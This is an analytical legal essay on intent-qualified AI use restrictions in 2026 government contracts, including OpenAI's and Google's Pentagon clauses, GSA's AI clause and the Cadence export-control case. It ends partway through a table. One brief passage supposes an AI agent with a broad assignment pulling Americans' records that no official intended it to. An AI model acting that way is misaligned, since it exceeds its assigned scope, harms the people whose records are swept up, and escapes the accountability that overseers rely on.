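# Whether AI usage restrictions that depend on intent or knowledge can be enforced

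## What it means to ban a use only when it is intended or known

Companies that sell artificial intelligence models attach acceptable-use terms, which list what a customer may not do with the model. Some of the terms that US government agencies have accepted forbid a use, such as surveillance of Americans, only when it is "intentional" or "deliberate". OpenAI's 2026 contract with the Pentagon contains such wording. A term like this is an intent-qualified restriction, which a user breaks only by acting with a stated mental state, such as intent or knowledge. Export control, sanctions and surveillance law have long used similar wording, and courts and regulators have much experience of trying to prove what another person knew or meant.

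### The parts of a breach

Anyone who alleges a breach of a use restriction must show that a forbidden act took place and that the party bound by the restriction did it. For example, if a contract forbids an agency to use a model for surveillance of U.S. persons (in surveillance law, citizens, permanent residents and U.S. organizations), the forbidden act is a search that tracks such a person. Tying the search to the agency can be hard, because it may have come from an employee, a contractor using a shared login, or software that runs searches automatically. If the contract bans only intentional surveillance, the accuser must also show what the user intended.

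Ordinary contract law does not require proof of intent. A builder who promises a roof by June and finishes it in July has broken the promise, however hard he tried. The word "intentionally" is therefore a concession to the buyer, because it excludes from the ban every search that the accuser can document but cannot show was intentional.

There are decent reasons to limit a ban to intended or known uses. An agency that searches large collections of records cannot promise that no American's record will ever turn up, and few people would want to treat an official's honest mistake about someone's nationality like a decision to spy on a neighbor. But the limit also protects an official who has learned not to ask whether someone is American.

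### From purpose down to nothing at all

American lawyers take most of their vocabulary for states of mind from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for state legislatures published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practitioners. The Code was meant to replace older words without a fixed meaning, such as "maliciously", with four defined terms: purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, these run from most to least culpable. The Code covers crimes, not contracts, so a court reading an AI contract would start from the contract's own definitions and the ordinary meaning of its words. Still, a judge or contract lawyer is likely to have the Code's distinctions in mind.

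The scale also includes willful blindness, which judges developed and which belongs just below knowledge, and strict liability, which is at the bottom. Civil rules often use "reason to know" where the Code uses negligence. One example is an official who is subject to a ban on surveillance of U.S. persons and uses an AI model to search a database of phone-location records.

Purpose ranks highest. A person acts purposely toward a result when causing it is his "conscious object", and the Code treats "intentionally" as a synonym. The official acts purposely if he types in the name of an American journalist because he wants to find out whom she has been meeting.

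Actual knowledge requires awareness but not desire. Under the Code, it is enough to be aware of the relevant circumstance or, where a result is at issue, to be aware that it is "practically certain" to follow. The official might instead ask for every phone that passed a foreign consulate last week, looking for foreign intelligence officers but knowing that most phones on that street belong to Americans.

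The difference between those two searches matters a great deal for a contract that says "intentionally". In the consulate search, the official was not trying to track Americans, and under the Code's definition a result he merely foresaw does not count as his purpose. But where the issue is a circumstance rather than a result, awareness is enough for purpose under the Code. The answer therefore depends on whether the nationality of the phones' owners is a circumstance of the search or the tracking of Americans is a result of it. An agency's lawyer would call the Americans' records a by-product, while a vendor's lawyer would say that the official chose a search he knew to be a search of Americans. I don't think the word "intentionally" alone settles this, so a drafter who cares about the answer has to state it in the contract.

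Willful blindness means suspecting the truth and deliberately avoiding learning it. The US Supreme Court defined it in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011, text on FindLaw), a patent case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied everything but the cosmetic features of a fryer made by the French company SEB. It had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and cleared the product. SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing American retailers to infringe, and the Court held that liability for inducement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe a patent.

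Pentalpha lost anyway, by eight votes to one. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that willful blindness can satisfy a knowledge requirement if the defendant subjectively believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately acts to avoid learning of it. He could see no reason for Pentalpha's chief executive to keep the lawyer in the dark except to manufacture deniability. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that the Court had never before let willful blindness substitute for actual knowledge. The official in the database example would be willfully blind in this sense if he believed his target was probably American, saw that the system offered a citizenship check, and switched it off before searching.

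In *Global-Tech*, Alito rejected the lower court's standard of "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, partly because it required no active effort to avoid the truth. The *Model Penal Code* standard is easier to meet, because it treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge unless the person actually believes the fact to be false. So an official who thinks his target is very likely American, and simply goes ahead, has knowledge under the Code but is not willfully blind under *Global-Tech*, because he did nothing to avoid learning the truth.

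Justice Anthony Kennedy, the lone dissenter, objected that willful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not widen a rule by analogy. In his view, a person can think something highly probable and still conclude that it is false. Under a contract that bans only intentional use, an agency could extend his argument by saying that even if willful blindness can substitute for knowledge, it does not follow that it can substitute for intent.

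A person can be reckless without believing that a fact is highly probable or deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. Under the Code, a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and the disregard must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. For example, the official has a list of numbers from an informant, realizes that several may be American, and runs them all without checking.

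Under a "reason to know" standard, the accuser has only to show that a reasonable person would have realized the truth from the available facts, even if the official did not. For example, the official may have a phone number with an Ohio area code and a billing address in Cleveland but never connect the two. The Code's version, negligence, is harder to prove because it requires a gross departure from reasonable care. US export-control rules include a form of "reason to know" in their definition of knowledge.

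Under strict liability, the act alone is a violation. If the official checks the target's nationality and the database wrongly lists him as a foreigner, the search is still a breach. The Code limits this standard to minor offenses and to statutes where the legislature clearly intended it. Strict liability also applies to the builder's promise about the roof and to most other promises in contracts.

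An accuser can satisfy a weaker standard by proving a stricter one. Evidence that the official was trying to find the journalist would satisfy a "reason to know" clause, but an Ohio area code alone would not satisfy a clause that requires purpose.

It can also be unclear how much of a sentence a mental-state word governs. Alito's example is a used-car salesman who knowingly induces a customer to buy a damaged car, which could mean that he knew about the damage or only that he knew he was selling a car. The Code applies a stated mental state to every material element of the offense unless a contrary purpose plainly appears. Under that rule, a ban on intentional surveillance of U.S. persons does not cover an official who deliberately tracks an American he believes is Canadian.

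The same word leaves unclear whether the user must know that he is breaking a rule. Under the Code, he generally need not, so an official who had never read the acceptable-use terms could still act intentionally. In *Global-Tech*, however, the Court read the patent statute to require knowledge that the acts infringed a patent.

### How sure the judge has to be

Which state of mind must be proved is a separate question from how certain the proof must be. American courts use three main standards of proof. The usual standard in civil cases, including claims for breach of contract, is preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. Courts often require clear and convincing evidence, meaning that the claim is highly probable, for accusations such as fraud. Criminal convictions require proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

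Any of these standards of proof can be combined with any mental-state requirement, and a low standard does not make up for a demanding requirement. In the consulate search, if the contract imposed strict liability, a reliable log showing the official's account, the query and the Americans' records might prove the breach beyond a reasonable doubt. If the contract required purpose, the same log might not be enough even under the preponderance standard, because it fits a search for foreign spies at least as well as a search for Americans.

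Kennedy wrote in his dissent that a jury has no direct access to the defendant's mind and must often infer knowledge from conduct. The inference against Pentalpha rested on its choice of an unmarked foreign model, its silence toward its own lawyer and its chief executive's evasive testimony, none of which a record of the sales would have shown.

### How a vendor's terms come to bind an agency

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, agencies take commercial software under the license the vendor customarily gives the public, as long as that license is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs (*12.212 Computer software*). The government then has only the rights in the license. The Defense Department has nearly the same rule in its own supplement, DFARS (*227.7202-1 Policy*). AI vendors often put their use limits in those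 commercial terms, according to the law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). A ban written for ordinary customers can therefore bind an agency unless the two sides negotiate different terms.

In the simplest case, the agency or a central purchasing office deals directly with the AI company. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government, has such an arrangement with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reported in October that agencies would get 40 percent off usage-based prices with no minimum purchase.

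Often, though, another company stands between the model's developer and its users. A prime contractor, the firm that holds the contract with the government, may build a product on another company's model, or a cloud company may resell access to models from several developers. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company has a click-through agreement with its AI supplier that it cannot negotiate. The supplier's terms bind the company, but they bind the department only if the company has passed them on. Otherwise, the supplier would ordinarily have a claim against the company but not the department. The supplier may also be unable to tell which of the company's users ran a given search.

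Government terms can also override the vendor's. In March 2026, GSA proposed a standard AI clause with a license to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose", which would have left little room for a vendor's own bans. GSA's June draft dropped that license and limited use to the scope of the particular contract, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The final clause took effect on October 19. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that it takes precedence over conflicting terms of service and other commercial agreements, subject to an exception. A vendor therefore has to check its use limits against both the clause and the license.

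### The enforcer and the enforced

In most areas of law where intent decides the case, the government investigates. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, can subpoena a chip exporter's emails before it accuses anyone, and it can impose penalties if the emails show that the exporter knew where the chips were going. Legislators who write "knowingly" into such a law can rely on an investigator with the means to find out what someone knew.

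An AI contract with a government agency reverses the usual roles, because a private vendor has to monitor the government and enforce the ban against it. The vendor cannot subpoena the agency or fine it. It can ask questions, use its rights under the contract, and sue, in which case a court may order the agency to hand over documents. But it needs some evidence of a breach before a lawsuit makes sense, and the best evidence of purpose is in the agency's emails, tasking orders and officials' memories.

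GSA's new clause gives the government formal powers over the vendor. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the government may run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors of its own choosing, and may suspend use at any time. Contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours and give notice within seven days of changes that materially weaken the model's guardrails. The clause also defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works. A log of what officials asked a model, and when, would seem to fit that definition closely, and a vendor that suspected a forbidden search would most want to see that log.

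## The wording of the 2026 Pentagon AI contracts

The Pentagon set out in 2026 to remove vendors' use limits from its AI contracts. In a strategy memorandum dated January 9, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, committed to models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

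Under an "any lawful use" clause, the vendor's own list of forbidden uses no longer applies, and the law is the only limit. A vendor that objects to a use has to argue that the government is acting illegally, and the government's lawyers will usually have approved the use already. President Trump's national security memorandum of June 6 has the same weakness. According to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), the memorandum prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance of U.S. citizens with advanced AI, which still allows any surveillance that the government considers authorized and lawful. The memorandum also lets the government end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly departs from administration policy.

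Vendors negotiated the intent-based restrictions in the Pentagon contracts as exceptions to the lawful-use rule. Anthropic held out for firmer exceptions and lost its place as a vendor. OpenAI signed on February 27.

### OpenAI's February clauses

OpenAI has published only excerpts from its contract. The company's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted the day after signing, lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Unlike the red lines, the contract clauses have conditions attached.

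The first clause permits the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, "operational requirements", and established safety and oversight protocols. The department decides its own operational requirements, so that condition hardly limits it.

The weapons clause bars the department from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Because of the word "independently", the ban does not cover a model that picks targets for a person to approve, however fast the approvals come. The ban also applies only where another rule already requires human control.

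One candidate for that other rule is Directive 3000.09, the department's main policy on autonomous weapons. It calls for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, which a government lawyer could argue is different from human control. The directive is also not a statute, and Hegseth's January strategy set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive non-statutory requirements.

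The February clause on surveillance forbids "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". The authorities are the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, Executive Order 12333 (the main presidential order on intelligence gathering) and the department's own directives. An agency could argue that monitoring under any constraint, such as a supervisor's approval or a limit on how long it keeps the records, is not "unconstrained". It could also argue that location data that any advertiser can buy is not "private". The phrase "as consistent with" seems to allow whatever monitoring the listed authorities allow.

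None of these conditions concerns anyone's state of mind. To prove a breach, OpenAI would have to show what monitoring took place, what controls applied to it and what the law permitted. The closest the February text comes to a mental-state standard is a reference to department directives that require "a defined foreign intelligence purpose" for handling private information. But officials have to define that purpose, presumably in writing, so a court could ask to see the definition.

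### What "intentionally" and "deliberate" remove

Critics immediately attacked the February wording, and on March 2 OpenAI announced two additional sentences. The first bans "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance. It protects "U.S. persons and nationals" and applies "consistent with applicable laws". In the second, the department states its understanding that the limit rules out "deliberate" surveillance, tracking or monitoring of the same people, and that this covers buying or using personal data from commercial sources.

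The new sentences improve on the old ones by dropping the words "unconstrained" and "private" and by covering data that the government buys. They are also broader than OpenAI's red line, since they forbid domestic surveillance whether or not it is "mass" surveillance. But the ban now depends on what the user intended, a condition that the published February text lacked.

Suppose an analyst has bought a set of phone-location records and asks the model to find a foreign courier's contacts. The model analyzes the movements of 200,000 Americans and lists forty possible contacts. If someone complained, the department would answer that the analyst used the system to find a courier's contacts, and a log of the analyst's instructions would support that answer. The analyst knew that most of the phones belonged to Americans, but as with the consulate search in the previous section, it is unclear whether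 knowledge is enough for "intentionally". OpenAI has published no definition that would settle the question.

The February requirement of a defined foreign intelligence purpose could even help the department show that its surveillance of Americans was a by-product. A form on which the analyst wrote "identify foreign courier network" would be good evidence of that.

The qualifier also exempts honest mistakes about nationality, which may be reasonable, and it may exempt the willful blindness of an official who switches off the citizenship check. The January strategy orders the department to develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps without a person directing each one, for battle management and office work. If an agent with a broad assignment pulls Americans' records, it is hard to name an official who intended it.

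Other words in the sentence narrow the ban too. "U.S. persons and nationals" leaves out foreign students, tourists and temporary workers, even when they are in the United States. "Domestic" might leave out Americans who live abroad. OpenAI would presumably take "consistent with applicable laws" to mean that existing law already supports the ban. The department could take it to mean that the ban covers only illegal surveillance, in which case the sentence would add no restriction beyond "all lawful purposes".

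The second sentence helps OpenAI on some of these points. "Tracking" and "monitoring" are broader than "surveillance", and the department could not easily argue later that bought data falls outside the limit after stating in the contract that it understood the limit to cover such data. However, the word "deliberate" weakens OpenAI's position. The clause begins "for the avoidance of doubt", and such clauses usually explain a rule without changing it, but a lawyer for the department would say that the parties have explained "intentionally" to mean "deliberate" and nothing weaker.

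The March sentences add to the February ones, so OpenAI can rely on whichever applies. A sweep of Americans' data that the analyst foresaw but did not intend might fall outside the March ban and still breach the February clause, if the monitoring was unconstrained and the listed laws did not permit it.

### The critics and OpenAI's replies

*OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, an article in The Intercept, quotes an anonymous former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI. The official called the word "intentional" a "get out of jail free card", because the department could do as it liked and then say it had not meant to. The article also describes a Senate hearing in March 2013, when Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said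 no, and when pressed added "Not wittingly". Documents that Edward Snowden leaked a few months later showed that the agency routinely collected such data.

Brad Carson, a former under secretary and general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would regard it as "surveillance" if officials used a language model to build dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases. Carson is not a neutral observer, since he co-founded Public First, a super PAC that lobbies for AI safety regulation and gets part of its money from Anthropic, but his point about the wording doesn't depend on who funds him. The published excerpts do not define "surveillance", "tracking" or "monitoring". The broad words of the second March sentence meet his objection only if a court gives them their everyday meaning.

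OpenAI says the government could not loosen the contract's limits by changing the rules, because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today". That phrase comes from the company's explanation. In the clauses it published, only Directive 3000.09 has a version date, January 25, 2023. The statutes are cited with their years of enactment, which cannot be meant as version dates, since Congress has amended the 1978 surveillance act many times. Elsewhere the clauses refer to "applicable law" and to what department policy "requires", and a government lawyer would read both as the rules in force on the day of the use. OpenAI could reply that courts often assume the parties to a contract had the law of the time in mind. But the parties could have frozen the law with one more sentence, and the published excerpts contain no such sentence.

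Freezing the law as it stood at signing would also preserve whatever it allowed then. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, told an X user that the Pentagon had no legal authority to acquire or analyze commercially available data at scale. The Intercept disputes this, citing a declassified 2022 intelligence report that described the government, including the Defense Department, collecting such data. It also cites a 2021 New York Times story that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought access to Americans' location data without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval. On the department's own reading, the law at signing permitted the practice that worried critics most. The March sentence on commercially acquired information is the only published clause that clearly addresses this practice, and it forbids only deliberate tracking.

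OpenAI said that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, as with any contract, and that it did not expect to have to. The intent qualifier weakens that remedy, because a vendor that ends its contract over surveillance it cannot prove was intentional may itself be in breach.

OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. The published clauses do not include that promise. Carson did not believe it was in the contract, because it would keep the tools out of intelligence analysis during a war with Iran. Alan Rozenshtein, a former lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division, said that a real exclusion would be in the contract and that only releasing the document could settle the matter. He thought that either OpenAI knew its red lines were for show, or it and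 the Pentagon understood the contract differently.

OpenAI says it does not rely on contract language alone and keeps "full discretion" over the filters and other technical safeguards around the model, which a later section examines. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in early March that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the technology, according to a CNBC report that The Intercept cites.

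### Google's statement of what its system is for

In late April, Google followed OpenAI and xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, in agreeing to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful purpose" on classified networks, according to Fortune (2026). The detailed wording of Google's agreement comes from a report by The Information, a technology news site. Reuters, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, repeated the report but could not verify it. But a source confirmed the "all lawful use" terms to Axios, according to its article *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

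According to the report, the parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance. The same sentence covers autonomous weapons and target selection, and ends with the condition "without appropriate human oversight and control". The agreement also "does not confer any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

"Not intended for" records what the two sides had in mind for the product when they signed, but it doesn't commit anyone to do something or refrain from it. A ladder might similarly have a label stating that the maker does not intend it for use as a bridge, but someone who lays it across a stream hasn't broken a promise to the maker. "Should not be used for" comes closer to a promise, but drafters who want to impose a duty ordinarily write "shall not", as OpenAI's contract does, and keep "should" for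 advice.

Google could argue that the sentence is binding. Courts prefer a reading that gives every phrase some effect, and "the parties agree that" would be an odd way to introduce a remark with no consequences. The sentence about vetoes works against Google, however. Even if "should not" created a duty, Google has acknowledged that it has no right to control or veto a lawful operational decision. It could object to an unlawful one, but it could have done that without the "should not" sentence.

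OpenAI's and Google's clauses both mention intention, but OpenAI's refers to what the official meant to do, while Google's refers to the parties' intention for the product. If an official were proven to have set out to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, that would breach OpenAI's clause but might not breach Google's.

It is also unclear whether the final condition, "without appropriate human oversight and control", applies only to weapons or to mass surveillance as well. The sentence discourages all mass surveillance on the first reading, but only mass surveillance that lacks such oversight and control on the second. A Google spokesperson's statement in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* has the same ambiguity.

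Nearly 600 Google employees had signed an open letter against the deal by the time news of it leaked. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that the company "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google reportedly also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. If so, it has given up both contractual and technical control, whereas OpenAI says it has kept technical control.

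### What the released contract documents show

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that became public in September 2026 through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Most come from the prototype agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The companies would brief the Pentagon on their models and the risks they foresaw, and in return could receive briefings on military missions and threats.

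The only document that concerns a classified network is a February 27 amendment to OpenAI's contract. It provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including in "warfighting support settings". The government completely blacked out a section headed "System Oversight". If that section covers who may review the department's use of the model, it matters more to enforcement than any of the published clauses, because a vendor with no access to the records could not show what an official intended. It could instead cover something else, such as the department's oversight of the software. None of the released Google or xAI papers has a similar section, but as of September the government had not produced those companies' classified-network agreements.

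The other dispute is over how often the model may refuse. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that one released version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, called for "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models built for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper that both sides signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003.

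OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the company had never agreed to such language, that the document looked like an early draft from the department, and that the department had removed the phrase when OpenAI rejected it. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

A Justice Department attorney first told The Intercept that the document was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the attorney asked them to disregard that statement, and days later said the document was not the final version. The Intercept had asked for final documents only, and the papers it received had no draft markings. Both denials may well be true, since including a wrong file in a large release is an ordinary mistake. But outsiders cannot check them against the contract, because the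 government redacted all the text under the same "Mission Models" heading in the February 27 amendment.

If the model seldom refuses, limits on its use depend more on the contract's wording. A clause that forbids only intentional surveillance could then be enforced only after the analyst already has the list of forty Americans.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) included its own version of the lawful-use rule in its March draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause would have given the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive" license "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Under the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but the vendor would not have had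 to retrain the model or change its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior.

An "irrevocable" license would take away a vendor's usual response to misuse of its software, which is to withdraw the license. The draft allowed an agency and a vendor to agree to revise the license paragraph for a particular order, so a use limit could have survived, but only with the agency's consent.

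The draft would also have made a breach hard to detect. Vendors had to follow "eyes off" procedures that kept their staff from reading government data, including prompts, outputs and logs, except as strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to incidents. Vendors could use the data to perform the contract, provide technical support, and do anything else the contracting officer approved in writing. Monitoring the customer was not a listed use.

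Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) expressed "grave concerns" about the draft and singled out the license. Industry also objected. The June redraft limited the license to the scope of the contract and, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), to the commercially available features needed to fulfill it. Will reviewed the changes GSA made after more than 75 further comments over the summer and does not mention the broader license returning in the final clause.

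That clause is in force as a "class deviation", a departure from the agency's regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or adopts it through formal rulemaking. There is no date for that rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts. The June draft made the government's right to suspend use depend on unresolved performance problems, and the clause drops that condition. Cloud hosts, security firms and similar providers may have access to government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract, and a vendor would have trouble arguing that it needs to read an official's prompts to learn what he intended.

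## Cadence and the export-control standard of "reason to know"

The published clauses of the Pentagon contracts do not define "intentionally" or "deliberate". The Export Administration Regulations, which govern sales of American technology abroad, define the mental state that many of their bans require, and the definition covers people who suspected the truth and went ahead anyway. In July 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied this definition to Cadence Design Systems, a company in San Jose, California, that makes tools for designing chips. Cadence had sold to a Chinese military university through an account in another name. It agreed to plead guilty to a criminal charge and to pay more than $140 million.

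### What counts as knowledge

Section 772.1 of the regulations defines knowledge of a "circumstance", such as who will end up with a product. A person has that knowledge if he is positive that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur, or if he has "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". An exporter who thinks a customer is very likely a front for a banned buyer therefore has knowledge, even if he never confirmed it.

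BIS still has to show that awareness, and the definition lists two kinds of evidence of it. One is "conscious disregard of facts known to a person", as when a salesman reads a military base's address on a delivery form and ships the goods anyway. The other is "willful avoidance of facts", as when his manager guesses what the form would show and tells the staff not to ask for one.

This is easier to prove than willful blindness under *Global-Tech*, which also requires that a person deliberately avoid learning the fact. The export definition covers the salesman even though he avoided nothing. It also lacks the *Model Penal Code*'s exception for a person who actually believes the fact is false, although such a belief, if sincere, would be some evidence that he was not aware of a high probability that the fact was true.

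The definition in section 772.1 also lists "reason to know" and "reason to believe" as variants of "know", so "reason to know" does not have its usual reasonable-person meaning there. An exporter who carelessly overlooked every clue would lack the awareness that the definition requires.

BIS tried to widen the definition in *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004). Under the proposal, an exporter would have counted as knowing a fact if a reasonable person in its position would have concluded that the fact was more likely than not. BIS called this a clarification, because in its experience companies already treated "more likely than not" as a high probability. It received 18 comments, in which the most common objection was that the change was substantive, and it withdrew the proposal in 2006. By contrast, the U.S. Treasury Department's *§ 850.216*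 (2024), part of a rule on American investment abroad, lists actual knowledge, awareness of a high probability and reason to know as separate alternatives.

### From foreign bribery to exports

In 1988, Congress added the high-probability standard to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans bribing foreign officials, and the export regulations have included it since 1996, according to Carlson and Huneke's *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)*. In bribery cases, the standard covers companies that pay through a local agent and deliberately avoid learning what the agent does with the money. Carlson and Huneke cite *United States v. Kozeny*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2011. The defendant knew that corruption was pervasive in a former Soviet state, that privatizations there were especially prone to it, and that the press had accused his business partner of it. He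 had also put shell companies between himself and his partner.

BIS seldom used the export version against large companies. One likely reason is that it rarely has to prove knowledge. Its Entity List names foreign organizations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and shipping a controlled product to one of them without a license is a strict-liability violation. In late 2024, members of Congress criticized BIS for neglecting the full definition, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* (2025). The firm, where Huneke is a partner, considers Cadence the first significant corporate case based expressly on that definition.

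In an earlier, smaller case, BIS (2024) fined TE Connectivity, a maker of electrical connectors, $5.8 million in August 2024 for 79 violations. The company had shipped $1.74 million worth of wires, connectors and scanners to Chinese missile, military electronics and defense research organizations, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Fines US Business for Illegal Exports to Chinese Research Groups* (2024). BIS quoted the high-probability language in that case, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Clarity Amid Trade Compliance Confusion*. The facts were similar to Cadence's, since TE's representatives in China had also disguised some customers' identities. But TE itself found the violations and reported them to BIS, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint, and Cadence did not.

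### The customer at 54 Beiya Road

The National University of Defense Technology, in Changsha, China, answers to China's Central Military Commission. BIS added it to the Entity List on February 18, 2015, because it had used American processors to build the TianHe supercomputers, which US officials believed were used for nuclear weapons work. From that day, Cadence needed a license for any sale to the university.

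Cadence's subsidiary Cadence China had a customer called Central South CAD Center (CSCC), whose listed address was 54 Beiya Road, Changsha. That address does not exist, but there is a 54 Deya Road on the university's campus. BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* (2025) identifies CSCC as an alias for the university. Between September 2015 and September 2020, Cadence China made 34 sales to CSCC and lent it equipment 22 times, all without a license. The goods were worth about $45.3 million.

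### Who held the red flags

A red flag is a fact that should prompt an exporter to ask questions before going ahead. The order groups Cadence's red flags by the kind of employee who knew about them.

The sales staff in China had the most reason to know who the customer was. In May 2015 one of them, whom the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) identifies as the head of sales in China, told colleagues to call the customer CSCC or write the university's name in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". When sales staff requested training invitations for CSCC's people, Cadence China addressed the letters to the university's School of Computer and wrote that the university would pay the expenses. In a 2017 expense report, one salesperson named the customer as Central South CAD Center and, in two places, as the university. In January 2016 the account executive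 told a university professor that future projects could continue under the CSCC name or any other, and the professor chose CSCC.

Technicians visited the site. One described it as a "military based campus", and another said the facility had no email or internet access because it was military. In May 2020 engineers supervised an installation at the university's north gate.

Finance staff and senior managers had less direct evidence. In August 2016 the vice president for the Asia Pacific region wrote that CSCC designed chips for the TianHe supercomputer, which was the reason the university was on the Entity List. CSCC paid late, so Cadence repeatedly reviewed its credit. In April 2020 a credit manager reported that there was "literally nothing about them in English" online, and that a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. A finance vice president suggested relying on CSCC's payment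 history instead, and Cadence China exported another $15.6 million of goods.

The people responsible for compliance at Cadence seem to have known the least about customers' ties to the military. Until 2019 the company had one export control officer, who trained the China sales staff to report red flags such as these ties, but some of the staff hid them instead. In October 2019 a sales director had a colleague recall a weekly email that mentioned the People's Liberation Army in connection with CSCC and resend it without the reference.

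The compliance staff found the link in mid-2020, when a change in the rules on military customers led them to review Chinese accounts. They found no public record that CSCC existed, but Cadence's own files contained university email addresses for CSCC's contacts and records of hardware installed on the campus. Cadence cut CSCC off on September 10.

Cadence then agreed to move CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that was not yet on the Entity List. Cadence employees described CSCC and Phytium as "the same customer", and a deputy general counsel who worked on the transfer wrote that "we also know they are related". Cadence transferred software and design technology to Phytium until February 2021, and stopped before moving any hardware. BIS added Phytium to the Entity List that April.

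### How a company comes to know something

Export Law Blog, discussing an earlier and smaller case against Amplifier Research, complained that the regulations do not explain when a company knows something, or whether it knows whatever any of its employees knows. In the Cadence order, BIS reviewed the information that the sales, technical and finance staff each had, and concluded that, taken together, it gave Cadence China reason to know.

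This approach could mean that one employee's knowledge counts as the company's, or that BIS may combine what several employees knew, even if none of them knew enough alone. Cadence did not have to contest the second reading because the facts met the first. *DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities* (Duffy, Lenzner and colleagues, 2025) describes the case as centered on intentional misconduct by a few employees of the Chinese subsidiary. In the plea agreement, Cadence accepted responsibility for what its employees did, including those who had kept the truth from its compliance staff. The account executive had a financial reason to keep quiet, since commissions that may have come from CSCC made up almost half of that employee's pay in 2020.

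Companies can also fail to pass information down to their employees. Alpha and Omega Semiconductor had legal advice about sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, but did not give clear guidance to the employees concerned, who continued to ship. According to Baker Botts, the company paid $4.25 million for 15 violations, and BIS found that the company knew or had reason to know in eleven of them.

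People in a government agency also each see only part of a case. A database administrator may know that a set of phone records is mostly American, while the analyst who queries the AI model does not. Under a contract that bans knowing surveillance without stating whose knowledge counts, the agency would cite the analyst's lack of knowledge.

### The charges and the money

BIS brought 61 charges, and the mental state it alleged varied with the conduct.

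| Charges | Conduct | Mental state alleged |
|---|---|---|
| 1–56 | Sales and loans to CSCC | Reason to know that the university was the real user |
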